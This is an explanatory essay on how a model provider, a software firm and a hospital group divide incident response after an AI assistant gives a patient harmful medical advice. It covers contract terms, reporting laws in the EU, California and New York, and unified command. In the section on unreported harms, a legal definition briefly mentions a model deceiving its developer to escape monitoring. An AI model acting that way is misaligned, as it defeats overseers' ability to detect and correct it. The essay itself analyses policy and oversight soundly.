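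Suppose the model company's tests reveal the fault, and the company gives the results to the software firm in confidence. Under Anthropic's main terms, the firm can pass them only to employees, agents and advisers who need to know. Customers such as the hospital group aren't included, so the firm would need Anthropic's permission to share the results with the group unless the law required it. OpenAI's terms are similar, except that they also allow sharing with affiliates and contractors. The hospital group might have to decide without seeing the test results whether the assistant is safe to switch back on.

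Audits don't solve this, because the audit rights that OpenAI and Anthropic grant concern how they handle data. An auditor could confirm that Anthropic had stored the patient's message securely without asking why the reply was wrong. If data protection law requires an audit, OpenAI permits one up to once a year at the customer's expense, and treats the results as its own confidential information. Anthropic allows more frequent audits where there are signs of non-compliance, but its customers may use the results only to meet regulators' audit requirements or to confirm compliance with the addendum.

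The model company may also need permission to use the evidence to make a repair. OpenAI can use customers' content to provide the service and prevent abuse, but not to develop or improve the service unless the customer explicitly agrees. Anthropic may not train models on customers' content, although its data addendum allows debugging "to identify and repair errors that impair existing intended functionality". If the patient's exchange would make a good test case, the software firm should be ready to permit its use on the first day.

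Anthropic's main terms also allow a customer to have evidence deleted. If a software firm asks Anthropic to delete the firm's confidential information, Anthropic must do so promptly unless the law requires it to keep the information. A firm that feared a lawsuit might use such a request to get rid of evidence. The firm may have a legal duty to preserve that evidence, but the hospital has no contract with Anthropic that it could use to stop the deletion.

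OpenAI has dropped contract wording that would have helped with incident response. Its *Business Terms*, an earlier version of the agreement, required a company seeking indemnity to help investigate the claim, including by preserving and sharing the relevant prompts and replies. The May 2025 agreement still requires reasonable cooperation but doesn't mention preserving that evidence.

OpenAI's agreement bars either side from making any public statement about their relationship without written permission "in each instance". This could cause trouble in the first few hours of an incident. If reporters ask the software firm which company's model gave the advice, the firm can't safely answer until OpenAI agrees in writing.

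### The provider can suspend the service without asking the hospital

Both companies can cut off the software firm without consulting the hospital group. Each promises only to make reasonable efforts to notify its customer, which is the software firm rather than the hospital group.

OpenAI's broadest ground for stopping the service is a "Security Emergency", defined as use by the customer or its users that could reasonably lead to a security risk, a credible risk of harm, infringement or liability. The harm can be to OpenAI, the service or a third party. Dangerous advice to a patient seems to qualify, even without an attack. OpenAI can therefore have the right to stop the service over a reply that creates no duty to notify anyone.

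OpenAI limits its power to suspend access by promising reasonable efforts to keep a suspension narrow and to restore access once it has confirmed that the customer has fixed the problem. If one user's account is to blame, OpenAI can ask the software firm to suspend that account, and can suspend it itself if the firm is slow. In the earlier *Business Terms*, OpenAI went further and promised reasonable efforts to give the customer a chance to resolve the issue before a suspension. In the 2025 agreement, it promises only to try to notify the customer, and it can delay that notice where reasonably necessary.

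Anthropic's grounds for suspension are broader in some ways. It can suspend the firm's access because "any User" has broken its usage rules, and users include the firm's customers and the people they serve, so one person at one hospital could in theory cause all thirty hospitals to lose the assistant. Anthropic can also suspend service if supplying the firm would materially increase its costs, or if one of its own vendors cuts it off. It has to try to restore service as soon as reasonably possible after someone fixes the cause, but it accepts no liability for the consequences of a suspension. If nurses miss a patient's message because a suspension took the assistant offline overnight, the software firm can't recover its losses from Anthropic under that clause.

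A firm that sells to hospitals could also breach the healthcare terms without noticing. OpenAI's Healthcare Addendum allows only qualified people with the necessary licences to use the service, or its outputs, in healthcare activities. An assistant that drafts replies for nurses to approve could meet this condition, but it is much harder to see how one that answers patients on its own could. If OpenAI read this condition strictly after the patient's injury, it could treat the whole product as a breach of the agreement, which is a ground for suspension.

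Providers can also cut off access for reasons unrelated to safety. A version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for US federal agencies that buy through a reseller allows Anthropic to suspend an agency immediately, upon notice, if the reseller fails to pay Anthropic. An agency that has paid its own bill in full could therefore still lose access. A hospital faces a similar risk when it relies on a software firm's account, because Anthropic and OpenAI can both suspend the firm for overdue payments.

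### Who pays for a harmful reply

Both model companies promise to defend their customers against certain claims that the service or its outputs infringe intellectual property, but neither makes the same promise for claims about injuries. Under OpenAI's service terms, its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and the customer is responsible for legal compliance in any medical use. The terms also make customers responsible for the actions that OpenAI's "dots and related agentic features" take on their behalf.

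A software firm using OpenAI's services must also indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to the firm's application or to "Customer Content", which includes both prompts and replies. In the earlier *Business Terms*, the last part of the indemnity covered only the customer's input. The patient's claim would fall under both grounds, because it would concern the firm's application and a reply.

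Anthropic's indemnity is narrower. The software firm must defend Anthropic against claims related to inputs or data that the firm or its users provided, or to uses that break the rules. The patient's message and the hospital's leaflet are inputs, so Anthropic could argue that the patient's claim is related to them. The firm's lawyers would reply that her complaint is about the model's answer. The indemnity doesn't apply to the extent that the allegation arises from Anthropic's fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of contract.

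Together, caps and indemnities can leave the company between the model provider and the customer with most of the loss. Suppose the software firm paid OpenAI $60,000 over the past year and the patient's claim is worth $900,000. If she sues the hospital, and the hospital recovers the money from the firm, the firm can normally claim at most $60,000 from OpenAI. It would first have to prove that OpenAI broke the agreement, which is difficult when the agreement disclaims the accuracy of outputs. If she sues OpenAI instead, OpenAI can ask the firm to cover the full $900,000, because the cap doesn't apply to indemnities. A court might refuse to make the firm pay for harm that OpenAI's own negligence caused, but the firm would have to persuade the court to do so.

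None of these clauses limits what the patient can claim, because she isn't a party to the agreement between OpenAI and the software firm. The agreement's liability cap only affects how those two companies split the cost.

The Healthcare Addendum has a higher cap of $1 million or three times the year's payments, whichever is greater. For a firm paying $60,000 a year, that is much more than the standard terms provide. However, the cap applies only to liability under the addendum, which mostly concerns patient data, and the addendum disclaims liability for any advice or treatment a patient receives. The higher cap would matter if OpenAI leaked the patient's records, but it probably wouldn't cover the harm from her clot.

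Firms that build on beta services have even less protection. Anthropic limits its liability for these services to $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is lower, and owes no indemnity for their use. A hospital group has reason to ask whether the assistant relies on any beta features, because that information may not be in its own contract.

### The contract between the software firm and the hospital

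The hospital group's rights depend mostly on its contract with the software firm. OpenAI's agreement gives no rights to third parties, so the group can't enforce OpenAI's promises to the firm.

The software company BRYTER publishes a contract, *Addendum Claude*, that covers customers who activate its Claude features. BRYTER remains liable to the customer if Anthropic fails to meet its data protection obligations, and it will provide its data processing agreement with Anthropic on request. It also has to tell customers without undue delay if Anthropic loses its certification for transatlantic data transfers, or if something else threatens the legality of those transfers.

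Customers can also turn off the Claude features at any time through a function in the software. This may be the addendum's most valuable term for incident response, because it gives customers both a contractual right and a control they can use themselves. A hospital with the same arrangement could stop the assistant at night without waiting for the software firm to respond.

The clauses on liability and notice are about data protection, though. BRYTER's promise to take responsibility for Anthropic's data obligations wouldn't by itself make it liable for a wrong answer. Its notice clause covers changes to Anthropic's certification and other threats to lawful data transfers, not a discovery that Claude has been giving dangerous advice. A hospital that copied these clauses into its own contract would be well prepared for a privacy breach but would still need another clause to cover the patient's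 case.

When the software firm doesn't pass its terms on, the hospital can lose protections that exist one contract away.

| Between the model company and the software firm | What can happen at the hospital without a matching clause |
|---|---|
| Anthropic reports breaches of personal data within 48 hours | The hospital has no contractual deadline for hearing about them |
| Anthropic requires the firm to warn users that facts may be wrong | The hospital can't enforce the warning if the firm leaves it out |
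| OpenAI announces updates that materially reduce functionality | The hospital learns of the change from its nurses |
| OpenAI tries to warn the firm before suspending it | The assistant stops with no warning to the hospital |
| OpenAI's healthcare terms require the firm to disclose limitations | The hospital uses the assistant for questions it handles badly |

The law may fill some of these gaps, particularly for personal data. Notification deadlines also add up from one contract to the next. If Anthropic discovers a breach on Monday, it has 48 hours to tell the software firm. If the firm's contract with the hospital also allows 48 hours, the hospital may not hear until Friday, four days after the discovery, even though both companies met their deadlines.

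OpenAI's Healthcare Addendum requires a software firm to sign a written agreement with its hospital customer, which the addendum calls an "Upstream Customer". That agreement must require the hospital to follow the law and, if it receives the outputs, to let only qualified people use them in healthcare. The clause does not require the hospital to report a harmful output, or the firm to pass such a report to OpenAI, although OpenAI could use the same agreement to require both.

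### Why providers write these terms, and what buyers can object to

The companies give little explanation for these terms in their contracts, but some reasons are easy to infer. A model company sells the same model to a hospital supplier and the maker of a recipe app. It often can't see what either is doing with the model, especially if it has agreed not to retain their data or the model runs on another company's cloud. The software firm knows what its assistant is for and can test it on questions about knee surgery, which is a reason to make the firm responsible for checking the outputs.

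The volume of requests that AI models handle is a good argument against a duty to report every error. If a model answered 100 million requests a day and one reply in 10,000 was wrong in a way that could hurt someone, its provider would have to send customers 10,000 notices a day, which nobody would read. Any workable duty needs a threshold, such as a serious injury or a fault that testers can reproduce.

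Price also helps explain the limits on liability. The model company charges the firm for the amount of text it processes, whatever the subject. At $60,000 a year, it can't sensibly insure the firm against a $900,000 injury without charging much more. Anthropic makes this point in its terms, which call the limits on liability "an essential basis of the bargain".

A hospital could rightly object that it can't inspect or repair the model, and that only the model company can tell whether the fault affects thousands of other products. The model company doesn't know how customers use the model, which is a fair reason to limit its liability but doesn't justify keeping quiet about a fault it has confirmed. To warn its customers, it only needs to know which accounts use the faulty version.

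The model company has reason to consult the software firm before suspending service, because it doesn't know whether an account serves a marketing team or thirty hospitals at midnight. It needs to act at once against someone who is attacking its systems or trying to build a weapon. But if the fault is in a product's replies, it might learn within an hour of calling that the software firm can switch off questions about symptoms and leave appointment reminders running.

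US government agencies have obtained changes to several of these clauses. OpenAI attributes the changes in its federal agreement to procurement laws, which a private hospital can't rely on. Still, the changes show that the companies can do business on different terms.

| Subject | Change in OpenAI's federal terms | Change in Anthropic's federal terms |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Suspensions for breach go through the government's disputes process | Fewer grounds for a temporary suspension, but immediate suspension or termination on notice for a breach, as far as the law allows |
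| Customer's indemnity | Removed; the customer instead promises that its applications won't lead to claims | Doesn't apply to agencies that can't legally give one |
| Liability cap | Doesn't apply to injury or death caused by the supplier's negligence | Doesn't apply to injury or death caused by gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Changes to the terms | Material changes need both signatures | Most changes need both signatures, but Anthropic can make some policy updates itself |

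The difference in liability caps would matter to the patient's hospital. OpenAI's federal wording lifts the cap for an injury on proof of ordinary negligence, while Anthropic's version requires proof of gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing, which is much harder to get. Anthropic also warrants to federal buyers that its services are intended to operate in line with their model cards, the documents that describe each model's abilities and limits. If a model card described how well the model handled medical questions, a hospital with that warranty could compare that description with the reply its patient received.

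A large private buyer might negotiate for similar changes, and for terms missing from both federal agreements, such as a named incident contact, a right to logs or a warning before each model update. Private companies seldom publish the contracts they negotiate, so it is hard to know how often buyers succeed. A signed data processing addendum between Eigen, a software company, and OpenAI (2023) is public, but it covers data handling, not harmful replies. This secrecy helps the model companies, which know what each of their customers asked for and what they agreed to. A hospital's lawyer negotiating for the first time has the standard terms, the federal agreements and whatever colleagues at other hospitals are allowed to tell her.

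## Who must report to whom, and by when

Some reporting duties apply whatever the hospital's lawyer negotiates. The table shows the main ones in the EU, California and New York as of December 2026. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and market surveillance authorities are the national regulators that check products on sale.

| Law and status | Trigger | Who reports | Deadline | Recipient |
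|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73: in force, with little to apply to yet | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | The system's provider | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of EU law | Market surveillance authority where it happened; sometimes the AI Office |
| EU AI Act, Article 26: starts December 2027 or August 2028 | Serious incident that the deployer identifies | Deployer | Immediately | Provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority |
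| EU AI Act, Article 55: in force | Serious incident involving a model with "systemic risk" | The model's provider | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Medical Device Regulation: in force | Incident that caused, or might have caused, serious harm | The device's manufacturer | 15 days; 10 for a death or unanticipated serious deterioration; 2 for a serious public health threat | National device regulator |
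| GDPR, the EU's data protection law: in force | Personal data breach | Processor | Without undue delay | Controller |
| GDPR: in force | Personal data breach, unless risk to people is unlikely | Controller | 72 hours | Data protection authority |
| DORA, the EU's technology rules for finance: in force | Major technology incident | Financial company | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware | Financial supervisor |
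| California's SB 53: in force | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority |
| New York's RAISE Act: starts 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority |

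### The EU AI Act's main reporting duty

A "serious incident" under the Act includes a death or serious harm to someone's health. *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that the system probably caused the harm, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. For the hospital's assistant, the provider would be the software firm. After a death, the firm has to report as soon as it suspects a causal link, and within 10 days.

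Article 73 began to apply on 2 August 2026, along with the other provisions that the July amendment had not postponed, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But the amendment postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk until 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's own list of sensitive uses, and until 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products such as medical devices. In December 2026, providers therefore have a duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply yet. On the most natural reading, Article 73 has almost no practical effect until the later dates, though a cautious lawyer might still advise a firm to report a death.

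Some products will be exempt even after those dates. Under the European Union's amendment, the high-risk rules cover a system that was already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. If one copy was lawfully sold before the deadline, later copies of the same type and model are exempt too. The software firm could therefore sell an unchanged assistant to a thirty-first hospital in 2029 without new duties. AI products seldom stay unchanged for that long, and lawyers could argue over whether a new version of the underlying model is a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities, which might include an assistant for public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

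Article 26 will eventually require the hospital group to tell the software firm immediately about a serious incident, and then to tell the authorities. If the hospital group can't reach the firm, it will take on the Article 73 duties itself. It will also have to keep any logs under its control for at least six months. From the same dates, the firm and its model supplier will have to agree in writing on information and access, and the amendment adds fines for companies that don't comply.

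Article 73 may not require anyone to report the patient's clot, though. Software that advises patients about symptoms may well be a medical device. For medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already covers injuries. The software firm, as the device's manufacturer, would then report the clot under device law. If the assistant isn't a medical device, it probably isn't high-risk either, unless a regulator counts it as emergency patient triage, which is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

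A model company that sold its own high-risk assistant would normally report to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The AI Office would then pass the information to the authority in the company's home country, which may not be where the harm happened. This arrangement doesn't cover medical devices.

The Act gave the European Commission until 2 August 2025 to publish guidance on Article 73. The Commission published a draft that September, with a reporting template, and took comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026. Companies that based their procedures on the draft should check them against the Commission's latest text.

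### Reports by the model company

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. The Commission has published a template for these reports, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing one isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

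The Act's only deadline is "without undue delay", but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more specific. Model companies can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. According to a summary of its safety chapter by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, signatories must submit an initial report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must keep the records for at least five years.

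They must also give software firms, users and other third parties a clear way to report incidents to them. The hospital group could then warn the model company directly, provided it knows where to send the warning. The institute reviewed company publications up to October 2025 and found no information on serious-incident reporting frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

### Data breaches, attacks and banks

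Under the GDPR, the hospital group is normally the controller, which decides why and how to use patients' data. The software firm is its processor, which handles the data for it, and the model company is usually a further processor working for the firm. If the model company leaks data, it tells the firm, the firm tells the hospital, and the hospital tells the authority. The hospital must also tell the patients if the breach is likely to put them at high risk.

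European data protection regulators generally consider a controller aware of a processor's breach once the processor tells it. The hospital therefore gets its full 72 hours to report even if its suppliers took a week to pass on the news, though that delay may have broken the law. In November 2025, the Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting the reporting duty to high-risk breaches, so a hospital should check the current text before putting 72 hours in its plan.

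A cyberattack can trigger further reporting deadlines. Under Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, makers of software and connected devices must send an early warning within 24 hours when attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, or after a severe security incident. Medical devices are exempt. The article has applied since 11 September 2026, according to Prighter's *Chapter 8*, a copy of the law's final provisions. The NIS2 Directive, another EU cybersecurity law, sets a similar 24-hour limit for many hospitals and cloud companies after a significant incident.

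Banks have the shortest deadlines. Suppose a bank uses an assistant like the hospital's, and an attack on the software firm takes the assistant offline and exposes customers' messages. DORA requires the bank to decide whether the incident is major, based on factors such as how many customers it affects and how long it lasts. If it is, the bank has four hours to notify its supervisor. The bank must then send a fuller report within 72 hours of that notification, and a final one about a month later.

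The software firm doesn't report to the bank's supervisor, but the bank's contract must require the firm to help during such an incident. DORA also lets a bank hire another company to file its reports, as long as the bank stays fully responsible for them. The three companies in an AI incident could do the same, with one preparing the reports and each staying responsible for its own.

### California and New York

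SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which are companies that train foundation models with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

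New York will require developers to report an incident within 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier if it learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. Without the second test, a company could delay the deadline by putting off its own decision. California's law refers only to "discovering" an incident, which leaves more room to dispute when the reporting period starts.

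Neither law requires the software firm or the hospital group to report anything unless it trains a frontier model. In California, members of the public can also report critical safety incidents through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

Both states can let developers comply by following an equivalent federal rule. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act would each create a federal regulator for frontier AI, but all three were still proposals in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

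### Which clocks start, and from whose knowledge

Suppose the assistant's reply about the swollen calf also quoted another patient's discharge letter. The hospital group discovers both problems on day 0 and tells the software firm the next day. The firm tells the model company on day 4.

| Day | Hospital group | Software firm | Model company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Finds the reply; its 72-hour data protection clock starts | Doesn't know yet | Doesn't know yet |
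| 1 | Tells the software firm | Learns of the clot; if the assistant is a medical device, its device clock starts | Doesn't know yet |
| 3 | Report to the data protection authority due | | |
| 4 | | Tells the model company | Learns of its model's role; its clock under Article 55 and the code starts, if the model has systemic risk |
| 11 | | Device report due, if the clot is an unanticipated serious deterioration | |
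| 15 | | Article 73 report due, if that article applies and the hospital's knowledge starts the clock | |
| 16 | | Device report due in other cases; Article 73 report due, if only the firm's own knowledge counts | |
| 19 | | | Report to the AI Office due, if the model company has signed the code and the 15-day limit applies |

These are the latest permitted dates. Most of the laws also require a company to report sooner if it can, so a company that establishes the cause on day 2 shouldn't wait until day 11. This incident doesn't trigger California's reporting deadline, and it wouldn't trigger New York's either.

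Days 15 and 16 differ because Article 73 is ambiguous about whose awareness starts the 15-day period. It runs from when "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer, becomes aware" of the incident. The reference to the deployer may cover only one that has to report for itself because it can't reach the provider. On a stricter reading, the software firm's 15 days start when the hospital becomes aware, so the firm could lose several days before anyone tells it. Until a court or the final guidance settles the point, the firm would be wise to count from the day the hospital knew.

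Most of the other reporting deadlines run from when a company learns of an incident, which can discourage companies from asking questions. The model company has nothing to report while it doesn't know about the clot, but it faces a deadline once the firm sends it the exchange. The hospital has good reason to want early warning from its suppliers, because its patients may need help, so nobody should time a warning around a reporting deadline.

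### One response, several reports

Chris Meserole's warning that people confuse reporting with response came from a longer argument. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), published in May, separates three activities:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight by an authority | Stopping the harm and repairing the system |
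| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, by a deadline | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Example for the assistant | The software firm warns its other 29 hospitals about the fault | The firm notifies the device regulator | The firm switches off questions about symptoms |

Appointing an incident commander doesn't change who has to report. If the hospital's 72-hour deadline arrives and the model company's lawyers want another week to agree on the cause, the hospital still has to file. If an agreement let any of the three companies veto another's report, one of them would eventually have to break either the agreement or the law.

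The companies can still coordinate by keeping one chronology, using the same name for the faulty model version and agreeing on how many patients have received similar replies. They can also show each other drafts before filing, as long as comments arrive in time. If the hospital reports 4 affected patients and the firm reports 40, the responders will spend a day explaining the difference to regulators.

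The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if regulators expect a finished analysis of the cause. Its members include companies that would have to file many of these reports, so they have an interest in longer deadlines and narrower definitions. The concern is still reasonable, but most of these laws already address it. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, California and New York allow amended reports, the GDPR lets controllers supply information in phases, and DORA splits reporting into three stages. On day 3, the hospital can report what it knows and say that it doesn't yet know the cause.

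Fear of publicity is also less of a reason to delay a report, because reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law and New York has a similar exemption. California's Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it reviews, in annual reports starting in 2027.

Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate without delay after reporting, and to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This doesn't seem to stop the software firm from switching off questions about symptoms to protect patients, but its engineers would have to tell the regulator before rewriting the system prompt to test a theory. A commander at the hospital needs to know this before she asks them for a quick fix.

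Within seven days of receiving the report, the authority must take appropriate measures, which can include ordering the product off the market. The authority could therefore make one of the most important decisions in the response, and no company's incident commander could overrule it.

The forum expects the affected developer's teams to lead most of the response. This suits cases where a model is stolen, because the developer has the evidence and the controls. It is less helpful when a hospital's patients are at risk and the developer doesn't know who they are.

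### Harmful outputs that nobody has to report

Whether a near miss must be reported depends on the product's legal category. If a nurse catches the bad reply in time, the AI Act doesn't require a report. But if the assistant is a medical device, the software firm may have to report the near miss, because device law covers malfunctions that might have led to serious harm.

Many harmful outputs fall below every threshold in the first table if the product isn't a medical device and no data breach or attack has occurred.

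| Harmful output | Why no report is due |
|---|---|
| The assistant dismisses a swollen calf, and a nurse catches the mistake in time | No serious harm occurred |
| It tells a patient to stop taking a painkiller, and he spends a week in avoidable pain | The harm probably isn't serious enough |
| It persuades 1,000 patients to wait a day before calling, and all of them recover | No patient suffered serious harm |
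| A bank's assistant recommends a mortgage that costs a customer €3,000 more than necessary | The bank's systems stayed secure, and the loss is probably too small to be serious harm to property |

The clot itself could also go unreported. If the assistant is neither a medical device nor a high-risk system, the software firm has no duty to report the clot under either set of rules. The model company might have a duty under Article 55, although it knows the least about the patient. But it may decide it has nothing to report if it concludes that the fault lay in the firm's system prompt rather than in its model.

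More victims wouldn't necessarily change this under the American laws. A critical safety incident can involve stolen model weights, loss of control, a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, or a catastrophic risk that comes true. In New York, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the model must also help to create a weapon of mass destruction, evade control, or carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight (New York State Senate, 2026). If the assistant's bad advice gave sixty patients blood clots, the model company would probably still have nothing to report there. California's definition is nearly the same, and Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53* also lists an exclusion for harm involving other software if the model didn't materially contribute.

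Reporting laws need thresholds for the same reason contractual notice does. The Frontier Model Forum recommends voluntary sharing of near misses and other early warnings. Sidhu and colleagues point out that established high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely used equivalent.

The forum's sharing agreement, which its members signed in March 2025, wouldn't fill that gap for the hospital. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange information in its pilot. The agreement covers exploitable flaws, threats to models and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, so a mistaken answer about a calf would probably not qualify. The nurse who caught the mistake would have to rely on the software firm to warn the other 29 hospitals, and no law in the first table would require the firm to do so.

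## Unified command and the other ways to divide leadership

The reporting laws and the standard contracts leave the three companies to decide who leads. California fire departments had a similar problem in 1970, when they struggled to communicate or work together while fighting a series of major wildfires. Fire chief Michael Terwilliger's *Unified Command at Wildfires* traces the Incident Command System to those fires. Emergency services across the United States now use the system, which includes a method for sharing command between organisations.

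### One commander and a plan for each shift

The Incident Command System gives responders a ready-made organisation that can start with one person and grow. The first qualified person on the scene becomes the incident commander, sets the objectives and does every other job until she assigns it to someone else. As help arrives, she can appoint officers for safety, public information and liaison with outside organisations, and chiefs for four sections. Operations does the work, planning tracks the situation and drafts the plan, logistics finds people and equipment, and finance records the costs.

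Everyone has one supervisor, and each supervisor usually directs three to seven people. If a dozen people are working on the hospital's incident, the operations chief might put one group leader in charge of the nurses phoning patients and another in charge of the engineers. She then has two people reporting to her instead of twelve.

Responders work in fixed periods. On most wildfires, according to Terwilliger, there are two a day, starting at 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. At about 10 a.m. the commander and her staff meet to check the objectives, divide up the incident and choose tactics for the evening shift. This meeting produces the incident action plan, which everyone on that shift receives at a briefing before starting work. A second meeting, at about 8 p.m., produces the plan for the next morning. A response to a faulty AI product might need a new plan every two hours on the first evening and one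 a day by the end of the week.

Command can change hands at the end of a shift or when someone better qualified arrives. The outgoing commander briefs her replacement on the situation, the objectives and who is doing what, and then everyone is told when the change takes effect. A senior person doesn't take over just by arriving. Because command can be transferred, choosing the first commander is less risky. The hospital's night manager can take charge when the nurse calls and hand over to the head of clinical safety two hours later, without anyone having to conclude that the night manager was the wrong choice.

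### Several commanders with one plan

Unified command replaces the single commander with a small group of commanders, one from each main organisation. According to *Unified Command*, a page in a training course from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), responders typically use this structure when no single organisation has the authority or resources to manage an incident. The commanders jointly approve one set of objectives and one incident action plan. FEMA explains elsewhere in the course that each organisation keeps authority over its own staff and equipment and stays accountable for them.

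Only the commanders share authority. One operations chief directs the work, and each employee reports to only one supervisor, according to FEMA's *Unified Command (Continued)*. An engineer at the model company therefore wouldn't receive separate orders from the hospital, the software firm and her own employer. The operations chief normally comes from the agency with the greatest jurisdiction over the incident, according to the *Unified Command Technical Assistance Document* (2007) from the National Response Team, a group of 16 US federal agencies that plans for oil and chemical spills.

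The National Response Team recommends a short, private first meeting. The commanders set priorities, say what their organisations can and can't do, agree on objectives, choose a strategy and pick a spokesperson. In the hospital's case, the model company might say that it can test the suspect version tonight but has no record of the patient's conversation. The software firm might say that only two of its engineers are awake. The group could then agree to stop the assistant from answering questions about leg symptoms in all thirty hospitals by 10 p.m. and, by noon the next day, to phone every patient who had received such an answer.

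To join the command, an organisation should have legal authority or responsibility for part of the incident, a stake in the affected area, and the resources to take part. Its representative should be trained in incident command, available to make decisions at any hour, and authorised to commit the organisation's money and people. A model provider would not meet the last requirement if it sent an account manager who had to ask her director about every decision.

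The commanders are supposed to agree, but the National Response Team insists that this is not "decision by committee". If they can't agree, they normally defer to the member whose agency has primary jurisdiction over the issue. Different members can therefore decide different issues. The hospital would decide whether patients needed a scan, and the model company would decide whether an earlier version of the model was safe to restore. It is less clear who would decide whether to switch off the assistant, because that affects both the hospital's patients and the software firm's product, and no statute gives either company primary jurisdiction. The companies would have to agree in advance on who makes that decision.

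### Helping, liaising and coordinating from above

Terwilliger complains that many fire chiefs believe they are in a unified command when they aren't. A chief who helps with a neighbour's fire is providing assistance. He can send crews and appoint a representative, who raises concerns with the commander's liaison officer, but the neighbour still sets the objectives. If the fire spreads towards his own town, he should join the command.

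Terwilliger got this wrong himself in 2002. He was commanding the response to a fire that had burned from federal land into a local fire district and threatened many homes. The district's representative didn't object to the plans for protecting them until after the morning planning meeting. Terwilliger blames himself for not inviting the local chief into the command, and the chief for not getting involved sooner. Similarly, if the software firm ran the response and sent the hospital updates by email, the hospital might not be able to object to the plan until the engineers had started work on it.

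Giving everyone a place in the command doesn't work either. After a railway chemical spill into the Sacramento River in 1991, Terwilliger's team gathered all the concerned parties in one room and asked who thought they should be in charge. More than 60 people raised their hands. The command ended up with representatives from only five organisations, and the rest worked through the liaison officer or became technical specialists.

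Senior executives may belong in a separate group that meets away from the scene. FEMA's *MAC Group Definition and Composition* describes a multiagency coordination group that sets policy and allocates scarce resources but doesn't perform incident command. On a call, the chief executives of the three companies could decide to pull engineers off a product launch or pay for extra nurses. They shouldn't choose which line of the system prompt to change, because the people who know the answer are already working on the incident.

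### Oil spills put the company inside the command

Most unified commands consist of public agencies. US oil-spill law is the nearest precedent for including a private company whose product or property may have caused the harm. The spill-response regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, describes a structure that brings together the federal and state governments and the "responsible party", generally the owner or operator of the leaking ship or facility. Responders used this structure on a large scale after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010.

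Of the three, the federal on-scene coordinator, whom the government designates before any spill, keeps authority over the response. If a spill poses a substantial threat to public health or welfare, the U.S. Code's *Title 33—Navigation and Navigable Waters* requires the President to direct all federal, state and private efforts to remove it, which the coordinator does in practice. An owner who fails to carry out an ordered clean-up without good reason faces a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation, or up to three times what the failure costs the federal spill fund.

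When the commanders disagree, they first try to resolve the issue themselves, then normally defer to whoever has primary jurisdiction over it. They can also take it to a regional team of agencies for discussion. But the coordinator can always direct the response, so a dispute with the company doesn't have to delay the clean-up. The National Response Team writes that the question is how everyone can work together, rather than "Who is in charge?" That emphasis is easier to adopt because the law already settles who is in charge.

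The company's place in the command is also conditional. The coordinator may bring the company into the command "when appropriate", according to FEMA's *Lesson 3 Objectives*, and can decide that no federal response is needed if the company is already handling a minor release properly. The coordinator can also direct the company from outside the command through an administrative order, as the National Response Team notes in other guidance.

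The spill law deals with liability separately. Taking part in the response doesn't reduce what the responsible party owes or remove its duty to act immediately. Others who help in line with the national plan or federal directions are generally not liable for the resulting clean-up costs and damages, which the responsible party pays instead. This protection doesn't cover gross negligence, personal injury or death.

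AI companies could copy some of this by contract. They could agree that joining the command is not an admission of fault, and that each will follow a response plan written in advance. They could also decide who covers the costs if one company's engineers make things worse while trying to help. But a contract between them can't take away the patient's right to sue, and the spill law's protection for helpers wouldn't have covered her injury anyway.

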